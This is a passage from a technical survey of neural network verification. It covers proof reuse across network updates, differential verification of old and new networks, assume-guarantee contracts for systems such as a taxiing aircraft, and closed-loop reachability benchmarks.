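Across all 48 set-ups, the fixed policy ran at 0.86 to 1.91 times the speed achieved without templates, and it was slower in 19 of them. Where almost nothing matched, its relative speed was between 0.86 and 0.92. By the formula, that means an overhead of roughly 0.09 to 0.16, so the 0.1 in the worked example is realistic.

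FastCert was on average 1.13 times as fast as the fixed policy. It was faster in 46 set-ups, tied in one and slightly slower in one. Its choice of layers and templates made a large difference for the PGD-trained digit network, where the fixed policy matched 0.5% of the questions and FastCert matched 89%. Where templates were useless, FastCert's sampling slowed verification by 1.6% on average, while the fixed policy slowed it by 10.1%.

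The reported speeds average about 1.1 times the speed without templates for the fixed policy and 1.24 times for FastCert. These modest gains are concentrated in networks trained with verification in mind. The ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network had no matches in any set-up. Convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, gained at most 8%. Fischer and colleagues had foreseen this difficulty, because each node in a convolutional layer reads only a small part of the image, so the effects of different changes stay separate until late in the network, when little work is left to skip.

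The experiments also leave out complete verification. FastCert speeds up bound propagation, but when the bounds are too loose to decide a question, Calzone and CoVerD normally use an exact solver, and templates don't speed up that step.

### Learned conflicts

Verifiers that use branch and bound can save conflicts, which are combinations of neuron on/off states that no counterexample can have. NeuralSAT, for example, uses conflicts within a single question. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, keep them for later questions.

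The small network also illustrates this. Suppose x₁ lies between 0 and 0.5, x₂ lies between 0 and 1, and the claim is that y never exceeds 0.8. If h₁ is on, h₂ is zero and y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 0.5, so the verifier records "h₁ is on" as a conflict. It then tries the case where h₁ is off and finds a counterexample at x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, so the claim is false.

The conflict still holds when x₁ is narrowed to between 0.3 and 0.5, so the verifier can skip the case where h₁ is on. In the remaining case, y = x₂ − x₁ is at most 0.7, which proves the claim. This proof is shorter because the verifier reused a conflict it found on the earlier question, even though that question had a counterexample.

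If x₁ may instead go up to 1, the conflict is no longer valid. With x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ = 0, h₁ is on and y is 0.9.

Elsaleh and colleagues call the new question a refinement of the old one if it meets three conditions:

- The network is the same.
- The new input set lies inside the old one.
- The new set of forbidden outputs lies inside the old one.

Conflicts remain valid under refinement. Any input that has the excluded combination of states and gives a forbidden output in the new question would also do so in the old one, and the verifier has already shown that the old question has no such input.

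Conflicts can be reused only from a larger question to a smaller one. A proof of the larger question also settles the smaller one, so reused conflicts help only when the verifier found a counterexample to the larger question or ran out of time on it.

A verifier regularly has to answer several questions about the same network when a developer wants to know how far an image can change before the network's answer changes. The verifier tries one distance, then a smaller one if it finds a counterexample or a larger one if it finds a proof. Each attempt can reuse conflicts only from earlier attempts at larger distances. On 1,000 images of digits, reuse cut the average time from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds and raised the number solved within the time limit from 160 to 185, which still left most of them unsolved.

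The gain was larger for questions about a spacecraft docking controller, where the verifier halves the input set whenever it runs out of time. Each half is a refinement of the whole, so the verifier can reuse everything it derived in the failed attempt. The average time fell from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds, a speed-up of 1.92. These averages cover the 491 questions that needed splitting and exclude 189 that the verifier solved without it.

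In another test, the verifier searched for a small set of pixels that is enough to determine how the network classifies a traffic sign. Only 70 of 1,000 images produced any conflicts to reuse. For those 70, the average set shrank from 848.5 to 844.2 pixels.

Few of the stored conflicts have any effect. In the search for safe distances, the verifier recorded about 107 per image, and on average they ruled out a case or fixed a node's state only eight times. One reason is that Elsaleh and colleagues record every split made before the dead end, including those that did not contribute to it. A conflict with ten node states excludes far fewer cases than one with two. *PICID* (2025) describes a way to shorten conflicts by examining the proof that a case is impossible and keeping only the splits that the proof used. Both methods extend the verifier Marabou, so combining them would be a natural next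 step.

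## What is left of a proof after the network is changed?

Templates and conflicts save work only while the weights stay the same. Elsaleh and colleagues keep a conflict only if the network is unchanged, and the proof behind a template depends on the weights of the later layers. But developers keep changing the weights of networks they have already verified, and strictly speaking, the old proof no longer applies after any such change.

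The mildest common change is quantization, which stores each weight with fewer digits. *MUC-G4* (Li and Li, 2025) gives an example in which 1.24 becomes 1.2 and −2.35 becomes −2.4. Using fewer bits makes the rounding coarser. For a layer with weights between −1 and 1, the values a weight can take can be about 0.00003 apart in a 16-bit format and about 0.008 apart in an 8-bit format.

Pruning removes connections or whole nodes that seem to contribute little. Removing a connection is the same as setting its weight to zero, and the other weights keep their values. Fine-tuning resumes training in small steps to correct errors or adapt the network to new data. It can change every weight, though usually only slightly. Full retraining starts from random weights, so the new network may share only its task and layout with the old one.

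The small network from the earlier examples, y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) with inputs between 0 and 1, shows that some weight changes leave a proof reusable while others make its claim false. The old proof showed that y never exceeds 1.5 by splitting the inputs on the sign of x₁ − x₂. If an update changes the two output weights from (1, 1) to (1.3, 1.1), the same split still proves the claim. In each case only one node can be on, and its value is at most 1, so y is at most 1.3 in one case and 1.1 in the other. If the output weights become (1.6, 1) instead, the input (1, 0) gives y = 1.6 and the claim is false.

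A developer who kept only the old verdict, "proved", can't tell these two updates apart. Researchers have therefore saved more than the verdict, such as templates or the tree of cases into which the verifier split the question. The verifier can then reuse its earlier search, but it must check the conclusion again for the new weights. Researchers have also bounded the difference between the two networks. If the difference is smaller than the margin by which the old network satisfied the property, the conclusion holds for the new network too.

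### Moving templates to a quantized or pruned network

*Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks* (Ugare, Singh and Misailovic, 2022) presents FANC, a tool that builds proof templates on one network and transfers them to its quantized and pruned versions.

In the small network, the template was the square in which h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 0.75, because their sum is then at most 1.5. With output weights of 1.3 and 1.1, the far corner of that square gives 1.8. Shrinking the sides to 0.625 repairs the template, since 0.625 × 2.4 is exactly 1.5, but the smaller square matches fewer questions. An earlier question in which h₂ could reach 0.7 no longer matches, so the verifier has to finish the computation, which shows that y is at most 0.77.

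For each new version of the network, FANC adjusts the old templates until the verifier can prove the property from them with the new weights. It then uses the adjusted templates the same way templates are used within a single network. This saves time because adjusting an old template takes much less work than building a new one, and one set of templates can serve many versions. FANC also proves as many properties as the underlying verifier does alone, so a template that doesn't fit only slows verification.

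Ugare and colleagues tested FANC on four network architectures for classifying handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. They quantized the networks to three formats (16-bit floating-point numbers, 16-bit integers and 8-bit integers) and verified them against rotation, brightening, patches and changes to small sets of pixels. FANC was up to 4.1 times as fast as the verifier DeepZ alone, with a median of 1.55 times. They also removed between 10% and 90% of the networks' weights and verified the resulting networks against patches only. There, FANC was up to 2.8 times as fast, with a median of 1.48 times.

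The medians are a better guide than the maxima to what a developer would gain. They may still overstate the gain for ordinary networks, because all the networks in these tests had been trained to be robust. When Das and colleagues studied templates within a single network, they found few matches if the network had been trained in the ordinary way.

### Moving the tree of cases

*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) introduces IVAN, which saves a record of the splits, called a specification tree, when the verifier has to split a question into cases. The tree's root is the whole question, each split fixes one of the network's neurons as on or off, and the leaves are the cases that the bounds could settle.

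Reusing the old tree can't lead to a false proof, whatever the new weights are. For any input, each node in the new network is still either on or off, so the leaves of the old tree cover every possibility. If the verifier can prove the property in each leaf with the new weights, the property holds for the new network. If the bounds in some leaf are too loose, the verifier splits that leaf further, so a badly fitting tree can waste time.

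Ugare and colleagues illustrate the saving with a network of four ReLU nodes. Starting from scratch, the verifier computes bounds nine times, once for each of the four larger cases it tries and then has to split, and once for each of the five leaves. For a slightly altered network, it can skip the four larger cases and start with the five leaves.

IVAN reduces the work further by removing splits that did little to improve the bound. It measures a split by how much the bound improved in the worse of the two resulting cases. If the improvement was below a threshold, IVAN deletes the split and keeps only the branches under the case whose bound changed less. In the example, this leaves three computations instead of nine. IVAN also averages these measurements for each node and uses the averages when choosing new nodes to split.

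### How large a change the old tree tolerates

Ugare and colleagues also prove a theorem about updates that alter only the last layer, as some kinds of fine-tuning do. Write the property as C·Y ≥ 0, where Y is the list of outputs, and let E be the change in the last layer's weights. If the old tree proved the property for the old network, it also proves it for the new one whenever

‖E‖ ≤ LB / (‖C‖ × η).

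The bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared entries. LB, the margin of the old proof, is the lowest bound on C·Y that the verifier found in any leaf. η is the largest size, measured the same way, of the list of values entering the last layer. Changing the weights by E moves the outputs by E times the incoming values, so C·Y can fall by at most ‖C‖ × ‖E‖ × η. If that is no more than the margin, C·Y stays at or above zero.

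For the small network, the property is 1.5 − y ≥ 0. The old proof showed that y ≤ 1 in both leaves, so LB is 0.5. C has size 1. In each leaf one node is zero and the other is at most 1, so η is 1. The proof therefore still holds for any change in the output weights with a norm of up to 0.5. The update to (1.3, 1.1) changes them by (0.3, 0.1), which has a norm of about 0.32. The update to (1.6, 1) is a change with a norm of 0.6, which exceeds the limit.

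The limit is conservative. An update to (1.4, 1.4) has a norm of about 0.57, so the theorem doesn't cover it, but the old split is still enough to prove that y is at most 1.4. In such cases the developer runs the verifier on the old leaves.

Anyone who has stored LB and η can check the condition without running a verifier, so here the conclusion itself carries over. Ugare and colleagues have no such theorem for changes in earlier layers and leave that case to future work, although their experiments changed the whole network.

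### What IVAN gained

Ugare and colleagues report that, compared with the same verifier starting from scratch, IVAN was on average 2.4 times as fast on image classifiers and 3.8 times as fast on the ACAS Xu networks. The table gives the relative speeds for the image classifiers after quantization and after random changes to every weight. "Tree alone" means that the verifier started from the old leaves without removing or reordering any splits.

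| Network | 16-bit, tree alone | 16-bit, IVAN | 8-bit, tree alone | 8-bit, IVAN | Random 2%, IVAN | Random 10%, IVAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 2.51 | 4.43 | 1.07 | 2.02 | 1.65 | 0.87 |
| Digits, convolutional | 1.62 | 3.09 | 1.27 | 1.71 | 1.97 | 0.57 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 1.02 | 2.52 | 1.08 | 1.78 | 1.29 | 0.69 |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 1.43 | 1.87 | 0.75 | 1.53 | 1.42 | 0.96 |
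| CIFAR-10, deep | 1.64 | 3.21 | 1.15 | 1.25 | 1.32 | 1.05 |

IVAN sped up verification less with 8-bit weights than with 16-bit weights on all five networks. For the ACAS Xu networks, total running time improved by a factor of 9.5 with 16-bit weights and 3.1 with 8-bit weights. With 8-bit weights, reusing the unmodified tree gave almost no speed-up, and it slowed the verifier down on one network. Most of the benefit came from knowing which splits had been useful. This knowledge guides the search, and it seems to remain useful after coarse rounding more than the list of cases does.

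When every weight changed at random by 10%, reusing the proof was slower than starting from scratch on four of the five networks. The old tree no longer resembled the one the new network needed, so the verifier worked through poor splits. Ugare and colleagues consider even the 2% change larger overall than the changes quantization, pruning or fine-tuning make in practice. The last column is therefore a stress test, and reuse should work better after a typical update.

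The speed-up also varies widely around the average, and reuse mainly helps with questions that were hard to begin with. For one question about the 16-bit digit network, the time fell from 75.5 to 1.7 seconds because IVAN cut a tree of 345 cases to 28. For 83 others, the speed-up was below 1.2, but those questions took only about 16 seconds in total.

These results are from 2023, and the verifiers compared were slow by current standards. The one for image classifiers solved linear programs on a CPU. By 2025, the best tools at VNN-COMP solved every ACAS Xu problem within two minutes without reuse. Saved trees may help those tools too, but the measured speed-ups don't show by how much.

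### Later methods for compressed networks

*Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Olive, a successor to IVAN. IVAN uses the old tree to decide which cases to check, and Olive also uses it to decide the order in which to check them. It starts with cases that lie deep in the tree and have poor bounds. Bounds are more precise deep in the tree, so a poor one there is more likely to point to a real counterexample. One version always checks the most suspicious case first, while another sometimes tries less suspicious ones because the old tree may be misleading.

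Zhang and colleagues tested Olive on 1,445 questions about 15 quantized or pruned networks. Olive was clearly faster than IVAN when there was a counterexample, and about as fast when the property held. This is expected because finding a counterexample early ends the search, while a proof has to cover every leaf, whatever order the verifier visits them in.

Li and Li carry over conflicts instead of trees. Their tool, MUC-G4, shortens each conflict by dropping every on/off state that isn't needed for the contradiction, then checks whether the remaining combination is still impossible in the compressed network. If it isn't, the verifier has to search that part again.

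On quantized ACAS Xu networks, every conflict remained valid in 17.4% of the old proofs, and at least 90% of conflicts did in each of the others. Fewer conflicts survived pruning. Li and Li removed 20% of the connections from eight small networks for handwritten digits. At least four fifths of the conflicts survived in 47.2% of those proofs, but no more than one fifth survived in 16.7%. The two tests used different networks, so the results aren't directly comparable, though Li and Li also conclude that pruning disturbs the on/off patterns more.

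MUC-G4 was on average 14.1 times as fast as verifying from scratch on the quantized networks and 9.2 times as fast on the pruned ones. These speedups are far larger than IVAN's, but they were measured against a plain solver that Li and Li wrote themselves to measure the effect of the conflicts alone. They concede that the solver's overall performance may not be satisfactory. The pruned networks had at most 200 hidden nodes, and on three questions reuse was much slower than verifying from scratch.

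Their formulas for a quantized network also change only the weights and biases. A chip that computes with small integers usually rounds the intermediate values too, and a proof about rounded weights alone doesn't cover that.

### Fine-tuning and new inputs

Fine-tuning often comes with a change in the input set. For example, when a car encounters scenes unlike those in its training data, its engineers add them and train the network a little further. They then need a proof for the new weights and a larger set of inputs. Cheng and Yan (2020), in *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, keep the ranges that the old proof computed after each layer. They look for a layer where the new ranges fall inside the old ones, because the old proof covers everything after that layer.

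If only the input set has grown, it may be enough to recheck the first two layers. In one example, two inputs lie between −1 and 1, and the old proof uses interval arithmetic to store a range of 0 to 12 for a node in the second layer. When the inputs may go up to 1.1, interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 12.4, which is outside the stored range. But the node's true maximum is only 6.2, which an exact solver can establish quickly because it has to consider just the first two layers. The node stays within the stored range because the old bound was loose and allowed for values the network never reached.

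Cheng and Yan use a Lipschitz constant to avoid analysing the network again in some cases. If a network has Lipschitz constant ℓ, moving the input by some distance moves the output by at most ℓ times that distance. So if every new input lies within a distance κ of an old one, every new output lies within ℓκ of the old range. In their example, ℓ is 100, κ is 0.02 and the old outputs lay between 1 and 8. The new outputs must then lie between −1 and 10, within the range of −10 to 10 that the property allows.

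When the weights change, the verifier checks for each layer whether every value in the stored range before it still leads to a value in the stored range after it. Each check involves only one layer, so all the checks can run at the same time. If a layer fails, the verifier computes a larger range for its output and follows that range through the later layers until the result fits inside a stored range. In the worst case, the first layer fails, no later range fits, and the developer has to verify the whole network again.

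Cheng and Yan tested the method on a 1/10-scale car that follows a track using a camera. Across four cases, checking the enlarged input set took 0.16% to 5.27% of the original verification time. Checking the fine-tuned network took 4.19% to 37.52%, counting only the slowest of the parallel checks.

The savings are large, but the problem was limited. Existing tools couldn't handle the whole network, so Cheng and Yan verified only the layers after the convolutional ones and kept the convolutional layers fixed during fine-tuning. Their input set contained the values these fixed layers had produced on the track, plus a buffer. If fine-tuning had changed the convolutional layers too, the same input set would have corresponded to different images.

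### Bounding the difference between two networks

None of these checks measures how far apart the old and the new network are. Differential verification does. It looks for a number ε such that

|f′(x) − f(x)| ≤ ε for all x in X,

where f is the old network and f′ the new one. If the old proof showed that the output stays at least ε inside its limit, the new network satisfies the property too.

Subtracting the two output ranges gives a poor value for ε. In the small network, y lies between 0 and 1. With output weights (1.3, 1.1), the new output y′ lies between 0 and 1.3, so the ranges alone allow a difference of 1.3. This ignores the fact that both networks receive the same input. ReluDiff, a tool from 2020 by Paulsen, Wang and Wang, avoids the problem by computing bounds for the difference itself. If they are too loose, it splits the input set. Here the difference is

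y′ − y = 0.3h₁ + 0.1h₂.

Both nodes lie between 0 and 1, so plain intervals limit the difference to 0.4. The old proof established y ≤ 1, which leaves a margin of 0.5, so the claim about y′ follows without any new split. With weights (1.6, 1), the difference can reach 0.6, which exceeds the margin. The old conclusion therefore doesn't transfer, and in this case the claim is false.

A single bound ε on the difference between the old and new networks' outputs can be used to check many properties. A developer who has proved ten properties of the same output over the same inputs can compute ε once and compare it with the margin in each proof. For a classifier, the old network's winning score must have led by more than 2ε, because the winner may drop by ε while a rival rises by ε. The old proofs must have recorded their margins, which must also cover any allowance for rounding in the deployed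 program. If the old network only just satisfied a property, even a tiny update requires a new proof.

Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, return to this idea for networks that developers prune, and perhaps retrain, before deployment. They study which definitions of equivalence allow efficient proofs by differential reasoning, and propose one based on the network's confidence. The new definition gives guarantees for large parts of the input space, whereas earlier guarantees covered small regions around chosen inputs. This matters for reuse because a developer can transfer an old proof only to inputs that the proof of equivalence covers.

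### When the network controls a machine

For a controller, a small difference in output on the same input isn't enough to carry over a safety proof. Suppose two controllers steer identical machines from the same starting state. They first receive the same input and give slightly different commands. The machines then move to slightly different states, so the controllers receive different inputs from the second step on.

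Habeeb, Gupta and Prabhakar (2024), in *Approximate Conformance Checking for Closed-Loop Systems With Neural Network Controllers*, therefore compare controllers on different inputs. They call two controllers K₁ and K₂ (L, ε)-conformant if

‖K₁(x₁) − K₂(x₂)‖ ≤ L‖x₁ − x₂‖ + ε for all inputs x₁ and x₂ in a given set.

In this definition, ε limits the disagreement on identical inputs, and L limits how much a difference in the inputs can add to it.

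Take a machine whose next state is Ax + Bu, where x is the current state, u the command, and A and B fixed tables of numbers. Let d be the distance between the two machines at some step. At the next step it is at most

‖A‖d + ‖B‖(Ld + ε) = rd + ‖B‖ε, with r = ‖A‖ + ‖B‖L.

The distance starts at zero, so after k steps it is at most

‖B‖ε(1 − rᵏ)/(1 − r),

or ‖B‖εk if r is exactly 1. If every state that the old system can reach in k steps is further than this from any unsafe state, the new system is also safe for k steps.

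Whether the bound is useful depends on r. Habeeb and colleagues worked through a rocket landing from a height of 60, with L = 1 and ε = 2. In their model, ‖A‖ is 1.001 and ‖B‖ is 0.1, so r is 1.101. The bound is 3.2 after ten steps, but the same formula gives about 30,000 after a hundred steps, which cover only a tenth of a unit of time. In a second version, they lowered ‖A‖ to 0.801, so r falls to 0.901. The bound is then 1.3 after ten steps and never exceeds about 2.02.

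In simulations, the distance between the two systems always stayed below the bound. But simulated runs can't replace the bound in a proof, so for the first rocket the old safety proof would carry over for only a short time. The approach suits machines that damp out small disturbances by themselves.

To check conformance, Habeeb and colleagues join the two controllers into one larger network. This network takes an input for each controller and returns the distance between the inputs and the distance between the commands. An ordinary verifier can then search for a pair of inputs that breaks the rule. When the controllers weren't conformant, the verifier usually found such a pair within seconds. Proving conformance took longer, and the time increased with the size of the networks.

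### After full retraining

Habeeb and colleagues trained the five rocket controllers separately, with between two and six hidden layers in each. They could still compare any two, because their method uses only inputs and outputs. Templates, conflicts and trees of node splits, by contrast, are useful only if a node in the new network behaves roughly like the node in the same place in the old one. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) therefore describes incremental verification as reuse between networks with the same architecture and similar parameters. Ugare and colleagues state that FANC's templates can't be transferred between two arbitrary networks.

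Two separate training runs don't produce networks whose nodes match one to one, even if the layout and the data are the same. Reordering the nodes within a layer doesn't change what the network computes, as long as their connections move with them. A layer of 200 nodes has about 10³⁷⁵ possible orders, and the random starting weights influence which node computes what. The two networks can also divide the computation differently, with several nodes in one doing what a single node does in the other, so reordering the nodes wouldn't generally produce a match.

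Swapping the two nodes of the small network makes h₁ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), but leaves the output unchanged for every input. The earlier claim was that y never exceeds 0.8 when x₁ is between 0 and 0.5 and x₂ is between 0 and 1. Before the swap, the verifier recorded the conflict that no counterexample has h₁ on. After the swap, the input (0, 1) has h₁ on and gives y = 1, so this conflict is now false. A verifier that kept it would check only the case with h₁ off, where y is at most 0.5, and would report the false claim as proved. This is why MUC-G4 checks each conflict again before using it. The old tree would remain sound because it only lists cases to check, but after full retraining there is little reason to expect its splits to be good.

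The specification still applies as long as the inputs and outputs keep the same meanings. So does any theorem that holds for every network satisfying a stated rule, such as the result that a car in a crosswind stays on the road.

A proof's tree of case splits can also be useful after the network changes if the splits are on inputs. For ACAS Xu, IVAN's verifier split the ranges of distance, angle and speed rather than splitting on the network's nodes. A case such as "the intruder is within a certain distance" has the same meaning for every network with those inputs, whatever its size, so a developer could start verifying a retrained network from the old cases. Ugare and colleagues tried this only on quantized versions of the same networks, so it is unclear whether it would save time on a retrained one.

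It is also possible in principle to bound the difference between two separately trained networks, but they can disagree widely on inputs that were rare in the training data. The bound has to cover the largest disagreement, so it may easily exceed the old margin.

Developers can influence how much of a proof remains valid by choosing how they update the network. If they freeze every layer except the last and keep the change in its weights within the theorem's limit, the old conclusion still holds without a new search. For the small network, the change in the two output weights would need to have a norm of 0.5 or less. This limit also restricts which faults the update can correct, and a serious fault may require full retraining.

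## How do proofs about parts become a proof about the whole system?

The proof that a car in a crosswind stays on the road had two parts: an argument about the car and its surroundings, and a separate check that the network follows a rule. Engineers call this way of dividing a proof assume-guarantee reasoning. It uses contracts like those in ordinary software, except that one of the components is learned.

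### Swapping one network for another

Suppose an aircraft uses a camera to taxi. A vision network estimates the aircraft's position from each image, and a controller steers by the estimate. Engineers have proved that the controller keeps the aircraft on the taxiway as long as the estimate is never more than 3 metres off. Their proof doesn't depend on how the network works.

If a network's error is guaranteed never to exceed 2 metres, the engineers can install it and the aircraft is safe, because the proof covers any error up to 3 metres. If the guarantee is only 4 metres, the proof no longer applies and they have to reject the network. The aircraft might still stay on the taxiway with that network, because the true error may be much smaller than 4 metres, or the controller may cope with larger errors than anyone has proved.

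Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, write ⟨A, M, P⟩ for the claim that any system that contains component M and satisfies A also satisfies P. The simplest rule for combining two such claims is

if ⟨A, M₁, P⟩ and ⟨true, M₂, A⟩, then ⟨true, M₁ ‖ M₂, P⟩.

Here M₁ is the controller and the aircraft, M₂ is the camera and the network, and M₁ ‖ M₂ is M₁ and M₂ running at once. A is "the error is at most 3 metres" and P is "the aircraft stays on the taxiway". The word "true" means that a claim assumes nothing.

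The network appears only in ⟨true, M₂, A⟩. After retraining it, developers have to establish that claim again, but ⟨A, M₁, P⟩ still holds however much the weights have changed. A new network with a guaranteed error of 2.9 metres still satisfies A, even though it is worse than the old one.

Most guarantees come with conditions, so a safe replacement must guarantee at least as much as the original under at least the same conditions. If the old network was accurate to 2 metres in any daylight, and the new one is accurate to 1 metre but only in dry weather, the proof no longer covers daytime operation in wet weather.

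Contracts can also depend on each other. The vision network probably gives good estimates only while the aircraft is near the taxiway, because its training images show little else. But the aircraft stays near the taxiway only if the estimates are good. Both contracts would hold even if the aircraft were in a field and the estimates were nonsense, because neither contract's assumption would be met. Induction over time rules this out. The aircraft starts on the taxiway, so the first estimate is good. A good estimate keeps the aircraft on the taxiway until the next image, so the next estimate is also good, and so on.

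### From traffic lights to taxiways

In *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018), Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu proposed this method for systems that contain neural networks. Their example is a car that must stop within three seconds when a traffic light turns red. The contract for the brakes and the vehicle is that the car stops within three seconds whenever the network reports "red". Engineers can verify this with established tools. The contract for the network is that it reports "red" whenever the light is red, which again requires a definition of all images that show a red light.

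One approach is to verify the network over regions of inputs. An algorithm groups training inputs that have the same label and lie close together, and each group defines a region with a centre and a radius. A verifier then tries to prove that the network gives the same answer throughout the region. For the ACAS Xu collision avoidance system, this method started from about 2.7 million labelled inputs and produced safety proofs for 177 regions. In 125 of these, the network always gives the right advice. In the other 52, the verifier could only rule out particular wrong answers. That can be enough for some purposes. For example, a car that mistakes a green light for a yellow one is annoying but breaks no traffic rule.

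The proof about the whole car then covers only images that fall inside a proved region. Păsăreanu and her co-authors call such evidence conditional, and suggest that the car should switch to a fail-safe action whenever an image falls outside these regions. Regions might cover a useful share of situations for ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, but they would hardly ever cover a new photograph from a camera, which is also the weakness of local robustness.

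Five years later, Păsăreanu and colleagues turned the question around. They left the network out and computed what the rest of the system needs from it. The result is the *weakest assumption*, which a perception system meets if and only if the whole system is safe with it. It demands nothing unnecessary. The calculation works on a simplified model with a finite number of states:

1. Divide the possible positions and headings into ranges, and describe how the controller and the aircraft move between them.
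2. Check that the system is safe when the network is always right. This finds mistakes in the controller itself.
3. Let the network report anything at all, and mark every state in which the aircraft has left the taxiway or turned too far as an error.
4. Work backwards from the errors to find the reports after which nothing can prevent one.
5. Forbid those reports. The remaining sequences of reports are the assumption.

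The case study was TaxiNet, a 24-layer network that uses a picture of the taxiway to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and within 35 degrees of its direction. The coarsest model divides each quantity into three ranges, so the network has nine possible outputs.

Suppose the aircraft is more than 2.7 metres to the right of the line and is pointing further right. Going straight would take it off the taxiway, so it has to turn left. Three of the network's nine possible reports make the controller turn left, and any of the three is acceptable. One of them wrongly places the aircraft at the centre of the taxiway but gets the heading right. Safety therefore doesn't require the network to be exactly right about everything. The project's industrial partner used rules like this to work out what to require of the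 network.

The assumption stays much smaller than the model as the model becomes finer. When the position is divided into three ranges, the model of controller and aircraft has 99 states and the assumption has 7. With 101 ranges, the model has 92,709 states and the assumption has 301, and the calculation took about 80 seconds on a laptop. The assumption is the same for every network that gives these reports, so retraining doesn't affect it.

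The proof depends heavily on the model of the aircraft. The modelled aircraft starts on the centre line, pointing straight ahead, and nothing pushes it sideways. A network that always reported "centred and straight", whatever its camera showed, would satisfy the assumption because the controller would never turn the aircraft. On a real taxiway with wind and uneven ground, that network would eventually let the aircraft drift onto the grass.

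It is harder to prove ⟨true, M₂, A⟩, which states that TaxiNet meets the assumption. Păsăreanu and colleagues consider this proof infeasible because the network is complex and nobody can model the camera and the weather precisely. They propose monitoring the network's reports during operation instead, and intervening when the sequence of reports violates the assumption. The aircraft doesn't know its true position, so the monitor has to rely on the reports alone, which makes it stricter than necessary.

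To see how often the monitor would intervene, they measured TaxiNet's errors on 11,108 images and put these rates into a probabilistic model. In that model, the monitored system never left the safe range. But the probability of at least one violation of the assumption approached 1 as the taxiing went on, for both a more accurate and a less accurate version of the network. Any steady error rate has this effect. For example, a 1% chance of a violation at each step gives a 95% chance of at least one in 300 independent steps. TaxiNet therefore doesn't reliably do what the contract requires of a safe network.

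### Analysing the whole loop at once

Contracts can be overly conservative, because each part has to allow for the worst behaviour of the others, even if those worst cases never occur together. Closed-loop verification avoids this by analysing the network and the physical model together over time.

The verifier starts with a set of possible states, such as ranges of position and speed. It computes a set that contains every command the network could give for those states. It then uses the equations of motion to compute a set that contains every state the machine could reach before the network's next command. The verifier repeats these steps until the time limit. If no set of reachable states overlaps the unsafe region, the system is safe for that period.

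Combining proofs about parts is difficult because errors accumulate. Suppose the state x lies between −1 and 1, the controller gives the command u = −0.5x, and the next state is x + u. The true next state is 0.5x, so the range halves at every step. A verifier that stores only ranges keeps the fact that u lies between −0.5 and 0.5, but loses the fact that u = −0.5x. It therefore computes that the next state lies between −1.5 and 1.5. After ten steps, its range extends to about 58 in each direction, while the true state is within 0.001 of zero. Practical tools therefore use descriptions of sets that also record how the command depends on the state.

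ARCH-COMP, an annual friendly competition, compares such tools. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the eighth edition of its category for neural controllers, which covered four tools and twelve benchmarks. Some benchmarks have several versions, so there are 23 problems in total, including safety limits and goals the machine has to reach.

| Tool | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
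|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 14 | 7 | 2 |
| CROWN-Reach | 14 | 7 | 1 |
| JuliaReach | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| immrax | 4 | 1 | 0 |

*Problems without a reported result are left out, as is one on which immrax's result is unclear. One of CORA's proofs is for a smaller set of starting states.*

One benchmark is an adaptive cruise control. The car in front brakes suddenly, and the verifier has to show that the controlled car keeps a safe distance for five seconds. All four tools proved this, taking between 0.1 and 3.2 seconds. But the starting speeds vary by only 0.2, so the proof covers one narrow kind of encounter.

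The tools can prove less on harder problems. A spacecraft docking benchmark has gone unsolved for another year. Its simulated flights look stable, but the sets that CORA computes grow until they are useless, much as in the small example. JuliaReach could prove safety only after halving the range of starting speeds. In another benchmark, a cart balances a pole and the controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so ten seconds requires 500 rounds of calculation. CORA verified this benchmark only for starting ranges 40% as wide as required in each of four dimensions, which is less than 3% of the original set of starting states.

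The way a controller is trained can greatly affect verification time. In a navigation task, one controller was trained on single states, as is ordinary, and another on whole sets of states. CORA took 412 seconds on the first and 2.3 seconds on the second.

VerticalCAS is an aircraft collision avoidance system whose networks advise the pilot to climb or descend, and the pilot can choose how hard to accelerate. For one starting rate of descent, CORA and CROWN-Reach both proved the system safe if the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration, and both found a failure if the pilot always chooses the worst one. Only the model of the pilot differs between the two cases, so the safety proof for the first can't be reused for the second even though the networks are the same.

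In the other result, three tools proved that the controller for a single pendulum meets its target, while the fourth, immrax, found that it fails. Both verdicts can be correct because the tools analyzed different systems. The standard set-up lets the controller act at fixed intervals and holds each command until the next one, but immrax assumes that the controller reacts continuously. An engineer who moves a verified controller to a computer that runs it more often would therefore need a new proof, even if faster reactions seem like an improvement.

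The networks in the competition have at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, and Sasaki and colleagues point out that tools can analyse much larger ones in isolation. The organisers used the same benchmarks in 2025, and little except speed has changed since then. The research agenda *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (October 2026) describes a faithful model of a complete learning-enabled system as generally intractable, and recommends contracts at the boundaries between parts. It says the translations between parts also need checking, such as the step from a network's output to the symbols that a planner uses.

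### Contracts that hold with a probability

Most vision networks can't meet a guarantee such as "the error never exceeds 2 metres". "The error stays within 2 metres on 99% of trips" is more realistic, but the assume-guarantee rule as stated above doesn't apply to it.

Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025), in *ScenicProver*, present a tool that can. The user describes the surroundings in Scenic, a programming language for random scenes, which might specify how often it rains and how wide other cars are. Each part of the system gets a contract, and the tool computes a lower bound on the probability that the contract holds in a random scene. The bound can come from three kinds of evidence:

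- A proof in Lean, which gives a probability of 1.
- Simulated test runs, which give a bound that is correct with a stated confidence, such as 99.9%.
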